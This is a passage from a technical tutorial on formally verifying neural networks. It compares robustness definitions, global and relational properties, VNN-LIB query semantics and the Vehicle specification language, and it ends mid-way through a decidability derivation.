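| Lipschitz | L ≥ 4 |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, so here L = 4 and ε = 0.4 give δ = 1.6. The converse fails because standard robustness limits only the total change in output, all of which can happen very close to x₀. For example, f(x) = ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.01 and then stays at 1. At x₀ = 0 with ε = 1, its output changes by at most 1, but Lipschitz robustness requires L to be at least 100. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. That can be true of other functions, but not of ReLU networks, because a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces always has some finite L.

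Classification robustness and standard robustness do not imply each other. At (1, 1) with ε = 0.4 and δ = 1, every input in the square keeps its class, but the score falls by as much as 1.6, so standard robustness fails. The reference input (1, 0.4) scores 0.2, close to the boundary. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, standard robustness holds there because the score changes by at most 0.4, but classification robustness fails because the score can fall to −0.2, which changes the class.

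Casadio and colleagues argue that standard robustness handles uncertain inputs better than classification robustness does. They imagine an unclear digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, the class stays the same, but the confidence has risen sharply for no good reason. If a small change lowers it to 49%, the class changes to 9, though the output has hardly moved. Standard robustness rules out the first change and allows the second, while classification robustness does the opposite. Which is preferable depends on how the output is used, because a move from 51% to 49% can matter a great deal in a system that acts only on the class.

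A network can satisfy one definition of robustness at far more images than another. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, then checked them on 200 test images with the verifier Marabou, using ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The traffic-sign network trained for Lipschitz robustness had standard robustness at 97% of the images but classification robustness at only 4.5%. For the corresponding clothing network, the figures were 100% and 34%. Evidently, a change of less than 10 in the scores was often enough to put a different class ahead. None of the networks, including those trained for Lipschitz robustness, had Lipschitz robustness at any image.

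Standard and Lipschitz robustness imply classification robustness if the permitted change is small compared with the margin. At (1, 1) the margin s is 2, so it stays positive if it changes by less than 2. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a quick check based on this idea. For each rival class, the margin at x₀ must be greater than L·ε, where L bounds how fast that margin can change. Murray uses ℓ2 distance, but the reasoning is the same for ℓ∞. On the small network the check is 2 > 4ε, which gives the exact threshold, ε < 1/2.

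For larger networks, finding the smallest valid L is hard, so certifiers use an overestimate. One simple method limits how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiplies those limits. If each input of the small network changes by at most t, each hidden node changes by at most 2t, so s = h₁ − 2·h₂ changes by at most 2t + 2·2t = 6t. This gives L = 6, and the check then succeeds only for ε < 1/3. It fails at 0.4, although the sentence is true there, so a failed check does not show that a counterexample exists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, calls this kind of calculation certification because it returns a radius at which the network is robust without running a separate verifier. It also warns that different communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently.

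Researchers have ranked classification robustness and strong classification robustness in opposite orders. Casadio and colleagues say that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the threshold η is above 0.5. They assume that the outputs are softmax probabilities, so if class c has more than half the total, no other class can have as much. Flinkow and colleagues apply the threshold to raw scores and call classification robustness the stronger of the two, because class c can pass a threshold of 0.7 with a score of 0.8 while another class scores 3. But on raw scores neither definition implies the other, since class c can also lead with a score of −1 against −5, which keeps the classification but fails the threshold.

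Casadio and colleagues also define c differently. In their definition of classification robustness, c is the dataset's label for x₀, not the class the network gives it. If the network misclassifies x₀, the property is false even at ε = 0, with x₀ as its own counterexample, so it tests accuracy as well as robustness. Using labels can also create requirements that no network could meet. Suppose the data label (1, 1) as A and (1.6, 0.4) as B, and we require classification robustness at both for ε = 0.4. The point (1.3, 0.7) is within 0.4 of each, so it would need both classes. Casadio and colleagues warn about this kind of inconsistency when data lie near a boundary. Standard robustness cannot cause this inconsistency, because a network with a constant output is robust everywhere in that sense, though it would be useless as a classifier.

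The definitions are not equivalent, but a tool built for one can sometimes check another if we modify the network. Wurm shows how to turn a question about standard robustness into one about classification robustness. For the small network, the modified version has three scores: s − 2, 2 − s and the constant δ. The third score is at least as high as the other two exactly when s differs from 2 by at most δ. This works only if a tie counts as keeping the class. Standard robustness holds at ε = 0.4 and δ = 1.6, but the second and third scores are both 1.6 at the corner (1.4, 0.6). A verifier that treated ties as violations would wrongly return that corner as a counterexample.

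## Properties that compare several inputs or alternate quantifiers

A proof of local robustness at (1, 1) leaves open what the network does around other inputs. To cover every reference input at once, we can quantify it too:

∀x ∀x′ (‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ N gives x and x′ the same class).

This is plain global robustness, the property we tested by accident earlier when we left the reference input free. It is a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a program.

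### Why plain global robustness fails

Suppose the input space is a box and N gives class A to an input p and class B to an input q. The straight line from p to q can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Because p and q have different classes, at least one step joins two inputs with different classes, and that pair is a counterexample. The small network's failure for every positive ε is therefore typical, and only a classifier that gives every input the same class can pass.

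The argument requires a connected input space. If a gap wider than ε separated two regions, they could have different classes without violating the property. Restricting inputs to a grid does not avoid the problem unless ε is smaller than one grid step, because otherwise adjacent grid points must share a class, and therefore so must the whole grid. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses discretised inputs and a whole-number ε, and still requires robustness only for confident predictions.

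### Confidence thresholds and abstention

Continuous scores tie at the boundary between two classes, so softmax cannot give either class a probability above 0.5 there. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require robustness only where the network is confident. If conf(x) is the highest softmax probability at x and κ is a threshold, their property is

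∀x ∀x′ ((‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ∧ conf(x) > κ) ⇒ N gives x and x′ the same class).

Here the network has to be confident only on x. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this the asymmetric version and argue that it can be too strict. If a system rejects predictions below 80% confidence, a small change that turns a confident "dog" into a 60% "cat" does little harm. Their symmetric version adds conf(x′) > κ to the left side.

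On the small network, with h₁ and 2·h₂ as the scores of classes A and B, confidence exceeds 0.75 exactly when s is above ln 3 ≈ 1.099 or below −ln 3. The value of s differs by at most 4ε between two inputs within ε of each other. A confident input therefore keeps its class as long as 4ε ≤ ln 3, so the asymmetric version holds up to ε ≈ 0.27. Violating the symmetric version requires s to move from one confident region to the other, a change of more than 2·ln 3, so that version holds up to ε ≈ 0.55. At ε = 0.3, the network assigns (1, 0.7) to class A with confidence just over 75% and (1.3, 0.4) to class B with confidence 52%. This pair violates only the asymmetric version.

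Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead let the classifier F abstain, by giving an input the extra class ⊥. They require

∀x ∀x′ (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ (F(x) = ⊥ ∨ F(x′) = ⊥ ∨ F(x) = F(x′))).

If F abstains whenever its confidence is at most κ, this is the symmetric version again. Leino and colleagues build a network that abstains unless the input passes the Lipschitz check from the previous section for a chosen radius, so the underlying classifier is locally robust at every input that gets an answer. They prove that a network built for radius ε/2 is globally robust for ε. If two inputs at most ε apart got different answers, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, so the underlying classifier would have to give it both classes, which is impossible. For ε = 0.4, the small network could answer whenever s is above 0.8 or below −0.8.

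All these properties can hold trivially. A network that always abstains satisfies the last one, and a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the other two. This may have happened in the 2024 experiments, where Athavale and colleagues trained a network to classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 but proofs above 0.75, even at the larger distances in a range that went up to 1. If a distance of 1 spans the whole input range, the proof at that distance means that the network's confidence never exceeds the threshold. Otherwise all inputs would have to share one class, but the counterexamples show that both classes occur.

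A separate query, ∃x conf(x) > κ, can reveal the problem. For the symmetric version, at least two classes need such an input. The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, checks a few points for confident inputs as it runs. It found some on every benchmark except the aircraft collision-avoidance one, so the results for that network might be vacuous.

Another way to avoid the boundary problem is to limit the change in the output, as standard robustness does. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify

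∀x ∀x′ ((x ∈ Ω ∧ x′ ∈ Ω ∧ ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε) ⇒ |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ),

where N(x) is one chosen output and Ω is a box of inputs. The small network satisfies this for δ = 4ε, boundary included. On 817 problems, an existing approximate method proved 115, and their own tool, SABRE, proved another 204. The method is incomplete, so the rest may be true or false. In the image benchmarks, Ω is only a box around one seed image, in which each pixel can move by between 2/256 and 12/256. Although the authors call the property global robustness, these proofs cover only pairs of near-copies of a single picture.

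### Two copies in one query

The negation of a property about pairs begins with ∃x ∃x′, so negate-and-refute still works. Each hidden node now has one value for x and another for x′, so the query contains two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables. This construction is known as self-composition. For the asymmetric property on the small network, with ε = 0.2 and κ = 0.75, one of the queries is:

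```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun s ((a Real) (b Real)) Real
  (- (relu (+ a b)) (* 2.0 (relu (- a b)))))
(declare-const x1 Real) (declare-const x2 Real)   ; first input
(declare-const y1 Real) (declare-const y2 Real)   ; second input
(assert (and (<= (- x1 y1) 0.2) (<= (- y1 x1) 0.2)))
(assert (and (<= (- x2 y2) 0.2) (<= (- y2 x2) 0.2)))
(assert (> (s x1 x2) 1.098))    ; class A, confidence above 0.75
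(assert (<= (s y1 y2) 0.0))     ; class B
(check-sat)                     ; unsat
```

Each use of `s` creates a copy of the network. Because ln 3 is irrational, the query uses 1.098, which is slightly smaller. It therefore covers slightly more inputs than necessary, so *unsat* still proves the property for this case. A second query must cover the case where the confident input has class B.

With three or more classes, the condition conf(x) > κ is no longer linear in the scores. The 2024 method approximates softmax, which can shift the confidence by up to about 0.17 for three classes. Certifying a three-class network above confidence 0.9 therefore requires running the check with κ ≈ 0.73.

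TwoSafe goes through the two copies in step and bounds the difference between them at each node. This can be much more precise than bounding each copy separately and subtracting. In one example, Athavale and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a tiny network the same input. Separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1, while tracking the difference shows that they are equal. Some of their results, with a time limit of two hours, were:

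| Network | ε | κ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle physics (16 inputs, 80 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| Collision avoidance (5 inputs, 300 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition (561 inputs, 500 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
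| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |

The counterexample in the last row also disproves the asymmetric version of the property, because the network classifies both inputs with high confidence but assigns them different classes. For activity recognition, the proofs cover the whole input range, from −1 to 1 for each sensor value, so an ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of that range.

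### Monotonicity, fairness and equivalence

Two-copy queries can also check monotonicity, which means that raising one input never lowers the output. For input i and output N(x), it is the sentence

∀x ∀x′ ((xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ∧ x and x′ agree on all other inputs) ⇒ N(x) ≤ N(x′)).

In the small network, s is monotone in x₂ but not in x₁. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises s from 1 to 2, but raising x₁ to 2 lowers s back to 1.

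Individual fairness means that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same decision. If we split each input x into a sensitive part xₛ and the rest xₙ, one common formula is

∀x ∀x′ ((xₛ ≠ x′ₛ ∧ ‖xₙ − x′ₙ‖ ≤ ε) ⇒ N gives x and x′ the same class).

If ε = 0, any network that ignores the sensitive attribute satisfies this. If ε is positive and xₙ ranges over a connected space, the boundary problem arises again. A woman must get the same class as an otherwise identical man, who must get the same class as any woman within ε of him. Women within ε of each other therefore share a class, and a chain of such small steps puts everyone in the same class. Athavale and colleagues (2024) again add conf(x) > κ to the left side.

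Their credit network was fair for both gender and age above confidence 0.5. They also trained a network on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that judges and parole officers use to predict reoffending. For ethnicity, they found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 and proved fairness only at 0.999, which took almost three hours. When they ran the network on a counterexample, its true confidence was 0.969. So the network is unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the range in between is undecided because they approximated softmax.

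Equivalence concerns one input and two networks. We may want to know whether a network M behaves like N after retraining or after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits:

∀x (x ∈ Ω ⇒ M and N give x the same class).

If the change moves the decision boundary at all, the two networks will not assign the same class to every input, because inputs between the old and new boundaries change class. Suppose quantisation changes the weight 2 in the small network to 1.9. Then (0.93, 0.3) scores −0.03 in the old network and 0.033 in the new one, so its class changes. A bound on the difference between the outputs, |M(x) − N(x)| ≤ δ, is more useful. In this example, it holds with δ = 0.1 for all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1.

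### Test sets and certified accuracy

Many papers report how many images in a test set pass a local robustness check. For test images a₁, …, aₙ with correct classes c₁, …, cₙ, passing on all of them would establish the finite conjunction

∀x (‖x − a₁‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N gives x the class c₁) ∧ … ∧ ∀x (‖x − aₙ‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N gives x the class cₙ).

This can be true when plain global robustness is false, because the test images may all be far from the boundary. For example, the small network is locally robust for ε = 0.2 at (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though it gives them different classes.

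Certified accuracy, or verified robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a certifier proves locally robust. The share of certified images can be higher because it may include images that the network misclassifies. In one of Murray's experiments, a certifier that assumes real arithmetic certified 9,549 of 10,000 MNIST images for a network with 98.33% accuracy. If all 167 misclassified images were among those certified, the certified accuracy would be 93.82%.

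Leino and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.8% on MNIST for an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Under a standard attack at the same radius, the network still classified 81.9% of the images correctly. The share of images that it classifies both correctly and robustly is therefore between 62.8% and 81.9%. For the 19.1% of images in between, there is neither a proof of robustness nor a known counterexample.

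The 62.8% figure also proves nothing about any image outside the test set. It is a good estimate of the share of new images from the same source that the network would classify correctly and the certifier would certify, but each new image needs its own check. The abstaining network runs this check on every input. Its robustness guarantee covers all inputs, and certified accuracy measures how often it answers correctly, which is 0% for a network that always abstains.

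### A property with alternating quantifiers

So far, every property has begun with "for all" quantifiers only. Suppose now that the small network decides on loans, with class A meaning approval and class B refusal, and that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We might require that every refused applicant could get approval by changing each input by at most r:

∀x (N refuses x ⇒ ∃x′ (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r ∧ N approves x′)).

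The applicant furthest from approval is (1, 0), who has a score of −1. The best change of size r raises this score by 4r, so the property is true exactly when r > 1/4. Its negation is

∃x (N refuses x ∧ ∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r ⇒ N refuses x′)).

We can replace x with a declared constant as before, but x′ is now universally quantified. If we declare x′ as a constant too, the solver only has to find one refused x′ near x, and x′ = x meets that condition. The solver would then return *sat* even at r = 0.3, where the property is true.

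The inner formula, ∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r ⇒ N refuses x′), is local robustness at x. A counterexample is therefore a refused applicant x around whom the network is locally robust for radius r. To confirm one, we have to prove that the network refuses every x′ within r of x, which running it on x alone cannot show.

The difficulty disappears if the inner quantifier ranges over a short list. For example, researchers study whether one perturbation d can make a network misclassify every image in a fixed set a₁, …, aₖ. The property that no such d exists is

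∀d (‖d‖ ≤ ε ⇒ for some i, N gives aᵢ + d the class cᵢ).

"For some i" is a disjunction of k cases. The negation is true if a single d makes all k cases fail, so it can be written as a purely existential query with k copies of the network.

A loan application can be changed in infinitely many ways, so the quantifier has to stay. Solvers for linear real arithmetic with quantifiers can accept such a sentence, but they usually need more computation. The query language in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) cannot express it directly, because its assertions are quantifier-free and a query only tests whether some choice of inputs satisfies them all.

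## How query languages attach a network to a property

The scripts in the earlier sections included every weight of the small network, as is normal for SMT-LIB, where scripts are self-contained. Specialised neural network verifiers mostly use another format, VNN-LIB, whose queries contain only the conditions on inputs and outputs. The network stays in a separate file, in a common storage format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Roy and colleagues explain that this separation is deliberate. It lets a solver work on the deployed file rather than a copy rewritten as formulas. But the query alone no longer specifies the whole problem.

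### VNN-LIB 1.0

For the small network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.4, a query in version 1.0 needs only three lines:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X0) (<= X0 1.4)))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X1) (<= X1 1.4)))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))      ; not class A
```

Names starting with X stand for the network's inputs, and names starting with Y for its outputs. Numbering starts at 0, so X0 is x₁, X1 is x₂ and Y0 is the score s. As with SMT-LIB, the user has to negate a "for all" property by hand.

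If X0, X1 and Y0 were ordinary declared constants, this query would be satisfiable, for example with X0 = X1 = 1 and Y0 = 0. The ONNX file defines how Y0 depends on the inputs. With the small network in the file, the answer is *unsat*. If we change the weight 2 to 4 and save the result as a new file, the same three lines become satisfiable, because the score at (1.4, 0.6) is 2 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.2.

A query can also go out of date. The last line assumes that the network assigns (1, 1) to class A, which somebody found by running an earlier version of the network file. If a retrained network assigns (1, 1) to class B, the solver can return (1, 1) as a counterexample, even if the new network is robust there.

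One of the four defects that Roy and colleagues list in version 1.0 is that it has no formal syntax, so solvers accept mutually incompatible variants of the language. *TorchVNNLIB* (2026), a developer's account of writing a converter for these files, describes the diversity of files "in the wild", including non-standard operators. The converter first tries to match each file to one of five common patterns, which cover about 90% of files.

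Version 1.0 also has little expressive power, because it assumes a single network with one input and one output. To compare two runs of a network, users had to merge two copies into one ONNX file before verification. The solver then could not reuse what it had deduced about one copy for the other, and it verified a merged file that nobody ran in practice.

The other two defects concern what queries mean. Version 1.0 has no types, so a user cannot specify whether the numbers are real or floating-point, and two solvers could give different answers to the same query even if both follow the rules. It also has no formal semantics, which would define the mathematical problem each query poses. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver is correct, or that a tool that generates or simplifies queries preserves their meaning.

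### Declaring a network in version 2.0

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 in December 2025. A query now begins with a version number, then declares one or more networks, and then makes assertions about them. Without the version line, the robustness query becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.4)))
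(assert (and (<= 0.6 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.4)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

X and Y are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Each has an element type, here 32-bit floating point, and a shape, such as [1,28,28] for a greyscale image. With this information, a type checker can reject a reference to X[2], which does not exist, or a file whose network takes three inputs.

The declaration describes an interface without naming a file, and the user specifies the file for f when starting the solver. The solver matches inputs and outputs by their order, so the names f, X and Y need not occur in that file. A query still works after someone exports the network again with different internal names. Version 2.0 also allows queries about hidden nodes, but renaming can break these because they must refer to hidden values by their names in the ONNX file.

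Assertions are quantifier-free and can use "and", "or", arithmetic and six comparisons. There is no "not" and no "if … then", so the user has to push each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, turning s > 0 into s ≤ 0. Over the real numbers this is always possible. Floating-point formats, however, include the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as 0/0. Under the usual floating-point rules, NaN > 0 and NaN ≤ 0 are both false, so a network that outputs NaN would violate the property without satisfying the query. The user can cover this case by changing the last line:

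```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] 0.0) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

NaN is the only value that differs from itself, so the added condition picks it out.

For properties that need two copies of a network, the user declares the second copy as equal to the first:

```
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
```

Assertions can now relate X and Y to V and W. `equal-to` requires f and g to be the same file, not just two files that compute the same function, so the solver can safely reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The weaker `isomorphic-to` requires the same graph of operations but allows different weights, so it can be used to compare a network before and after retraining or quantisation.

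Isomorphic networks may also have different element types, but version 2.0 does not convert between types, and both sides of a comparison must have the same one. If a user declares one network with 32-bit inputs and outputs and the other with 16-bit ones, they can't assert that the networks receive the same input or that their outputs differ by at most δ. The user can compare them if the quantised network takes and returns 32-bit numbers and uses the smaller format only internally.

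### The network theory

SMT-LIB can fix the meaning of + and ≤ once and for all by naming a theory. For VNN-LIB, much of the meaning comes from ONNX, which keeps changing. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining the language relative to a *network theory*, a specification of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format. A network theory has to supply:

- the element types, such as float32, and the set of values that each one contains;
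- the tensors, the models and the rules for deciding which types they have;
- for each model, the mathematical function that computes each of its outputs;
- the meaning of the arithmetic operations and comparisons on these values.

A network theory serves as a background theory and also gives each model file a meaning. It must specify what a decimal such as 0.6 stands for in an assertion, because no 32-bit floating-point number equals 0.6 exactly. The nearest one is about 0.60000002.

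Each numbered release of the ONNX operator set is meant to have its own network theory. The solver reads the release number from the model file and should report an error if a query involves files with different release numbers. If ONNX adds a new number format, the theory for that release changes, but the definition of VNN-LIB can stay the same.

### What a query means

Given a theory, Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a function. It takes the models M that the user supplies and returns a truth value:

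M ↦ ∃X (a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ).

Here X stands for all the input tensors and a₁, …, aₖ are the assertions. For the robustness query, with one model f, this is

f ↦ ∃X (0.6 ≤ X[0] ≤ 1.4 ∧ 0.6 ≤ X[1] ≤ 1.4 ∧ f(X) ≤ 0).

VNN-LIB quantifies only the input variables. To evaluate the assertions for a given input X, one runs the networks on X and substitutes the results for the output and hidden variables. A VNN-LIB user therefore cannot leave out the equation for a hidden node, which was possible in the SMT-LIB script.

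The language also prevents a user from accidentally leaving ε unconstrained, one of the three closure errors from the section on local robustness, because every variable belongs to a declared network and ε has to be written as a number. The other two errors are still possible. A user can leave the reference input free by declaring a second copy of the network and forgetting to fix its input, or can assert the property instead of its negation.

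VNN-LIB therefore binds the query's input variables but leaves its networks unbound. The network f behaves like a free variable in that the robustness query is neither true nor false until someone supplies a model file for f on the command line. The solver must use the function in that file, whereas it could choose the meaning of a free function symbol in an SMT-LIB script.

An *unsat* answer therefore cannot be reused on its own. Its record must identify the query, the exact model file, and the versions of VNN-LIB and ONNX. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit the versions.

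### The missing definition of ONNX

VNN-LIB 2.0 is rigorously defined for any network theory, and its designers have formalised the definition in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. But to get a definite mathematical question about a particular file, somebody must also write down the network theory for ONNX, which has no formal semantics to base it on.

Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers. When they checked in 2024, ONNX's documentation contained no proper mathematical definition of it, only a sentence saying that the operator takes an input tensor and a filter and computes the output. Other entries refer the reader to the documentation of NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. ONNX also does not specify the order in which software adds numbers, which can change a floating-point result. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*,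 Wu (2025) told competitors that some counterexamples had been valid on one machine's hardware but not on another's.

A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues called its work "still embryonic" in 2025, and by May 2026 it had not announced a release date. Until such a definition exists, each solver implements its own interpretation of the operators. These interpretations can differ little, except in rounding, for a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, but they can differ more for some other operators.

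### The type "real"

Many existing solvers ignore rounding and treat the network as a function over the real numbers. Under a strict reading of version 2.0, they would be answering a different question from the one in a float32 query. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare all these solvers non-compliant, so they added a special type:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
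```

Writing `real` in a query lets the solver interpret the network over the real numbers, so the result may not hold for the software that runs it. The model file does not change and may still contain 32-bit weights. Formally, the query uses a second network theory, which replaces every element type in the original with the real numbers and every model with its real-valued counterpart. A model fits the declaration if its inputs and outputs have the right shapes, whatever number format they use. This gives another way to compare a 16-bit network with a 32-bit one, though only as functions over the reals.

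A query cannot mix `real` with other types, so choosing it applies to the whole problem. The choice of type states part of the fixed-interpretation assumption in the query itself. A reader who sees `real` knows that the answer concerns the real-arithmetic network, and that applying it to the deployed network takes a further argument. In version 1.0, a reader had to know how the solver worked to tell this.

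### Support for version 2.0

In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered solver developers ready-made parsers in several programming languages and help with upgrading. The Python parser can also convert version 2.0 queries into the format of earlier competitions, which should help older solvers read the queries that version 1.0 could already express.

In May 2026, Roy and colleagues reported that the teams behind several leading solvers had committed to supporting the new version, without naming them. They also said that VNN-COMP 2026 would use version 2.0 benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the presentation of the competition's results for 24–25 July in Lisbon.

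A solver can conform to version 2.0 without accepting every query the standard allows. For example, it may handle only one network at a time, as long as it reports this limit through a standard command. VNN-LIB installs each registered solver, runs this command and records the output in a database, which users can search for a solver with the features they need.

### Writing the property in human terms

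Version 2.0 makes queries more precise but not much shorter. Each pixel still needs its own bounds, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that generate such queries automatically. CAISAR can pass a single specification to many solvers. Vehicle connects to fewer solvers but also addresses what its designers call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network receives.

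*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, illustrates the gap with a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A network reads the car's distance from the centre of the road at the current and previous time steps, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The property to prove is that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

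Their proof has three parts. In Agda, they prove that the car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies a certain condition. If c is the current reading, p the previous one and v the controller's output, the condition is

∀c ∀p ((−3.25 ≤ c ≤ 3.25 ∧ −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25) ⇒ −1.25 < v + 2c − p < 1.25).

Before passing each reading to the network, the software adds 4 and divides by 8, which rescales the reading from a value in metres between −4 and 4 to a number between 0 and 1. In the second part of the proof, Vehicle translates the condition into one about these rescaled inputs. In the third part, the verifier Marabou shows that the actual network satisfies the translated condition.

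We can follow the translation by hand. Let x₀ and x₁ be the rescaled current and previous readings and y₀ the output. Then c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, so v + 2c − p equals y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The condition fails if the expression is too low or too high, and Vehicle writes one query for each case:

| Inputs | Violation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.09375 ≤ x₀, x₁ ≤ 0.90625 | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 |
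| 0.09375 ≤ x₀, x₁ ≤ 0.90625 | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25 |

The condition holds if both queries are unsatisfiable. Suppose instead that the solver finds x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.75, where the network outputs 0.5. The left side of the violation is then 2.5, which satisfies the first query. Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres, so the user learns that the controller fails when the car was 2 metres from the centre and is now at the centre.

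A Vehicle specification can contain quantifiers, and it can leave more unspecified than a VNN-LIB query can. For MNIST robustness, it may declare only the names and types of the network, the radius ε, the images and their labels. The user supplies all four on the command line, for instance with `--parameter epsilon:0.1`. The compiler inserts the values, negates the "for all" statements and splits the result into queries that a solver can handle. With one property for each image and one query for each of the nine other digits, 500 images would give 4,500 queries.

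Vehicle stores a tree whose leaves are the queries and whose other nodes are "and" or "or", and uses it to compute the truth value of each original property from the solver's results. It also stores a hash of each network and dataset file. If somebody retrains the network and overwrites the file, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof that relies on the result fails. However, according to its manual, Vehicle does not detect changes to a network file while verification is running.

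Vehicle doesn't extend what solvers can decide. It rejects non-linear conditions, such as those that multiply two quantified variables, and properties with alternating quantifiers, such as the loan example in the previous section. It also rejects ∀y ¬∀x (f(x) ≠ y), which contains only "for all" but is equivalent to the alternating formula ∀y ∃x (f(x) = y). It accepts a property of the form (∀x …) ∧ (∃y …), because neither quantifier lies inside the other and each half can have its own queries.

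Some quantities don't naturally correspond to real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues consider an input that is either "no" or "yes", which the software passes to the network as 0 or 1. A query can encode this exactly as x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but each such disjunction can make solving much slower, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. An *unsat* answer still covers both valid inputs, but the solver may return a counterexample such as x = 0.97, which means neither "no" nor "yes".

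The specification also has to describe the rescaling correctly, and the compiler cannot check this against the car's software. If the deployed code maps the range −5 to 5 to the range 0 to 1, a reading of 3.25 metres reaches the network as 0.825, not the 0.90625 implied by the specification. Vehicle's proof about the network would still be correct, but it would not show that the car stays on the road.

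## Which arithmetic theories make the sentence decidable

A sentence has a truth value in any structure, but there may be no method for finding it. For example, ∃x ∃y ∃z (x³ + y³ + z³ = 42) is true over the reals, because x can be the cube root of 42 and y and z can be 0. Nobody knew whether it was true over the integers until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with 17-digit numbers. If there had been no solution, their search could have gone on forever without establishing that.

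A theory is decidable if it has a decision procedure, an algorithm that takes any sentence in the theory's language and stops after finitely many steps with the correct answer. Any single sentence is trivially decidable, because either a program that always prints "true" or one that always prints "false" is correct, even if we don't know which. The theory of the integers with addition and multiplication is undecidable. Over the reals, decidability depends on which functions the sentences contain, and for a network those depend mainly on the activation function.

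### ReLU networks

Linear real arithmetic is enough for a ReLU network with rational weights, because each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. Stored weights are always rational, because every finite floating-point number is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, so a program can compare the constants exactly.

One decision procedure for this theory is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time. We can use it to derive the earlier result that the small network is locally robust at (1, 1) exactly when ε < 1/2. We start from the negated property, with ε free, and split it into four cases, since each of the two ReLUs can be active or not. If both are active, the score is 3x₂ − x₁, and the query is

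∃x₁ ∃x₂ (1 − ε ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 + ε ∧ 1 − ε ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 + ε ∧ x₁ + x₂ > 0 ∧ x₁ > x₂ ∧ x₁ ≥ 3x₂).

To eliminate x₁, we solve every inequality for it. Its lower bounds are 1 − ε, −x₂, x₂ and 3x₂, and its only upper bound is 1 + ε. A suitable x₁ exists exactly when each lower bound is at most the upper bound, or strictly less if the inequality was strict. So we can drop x₁ and write

1 − ε ≤ 1 + ε ∧ −x₂ < 1 + ε ∧ x₂ < 1 + ε ∧ 3x₂ ≤ 1 + ε,

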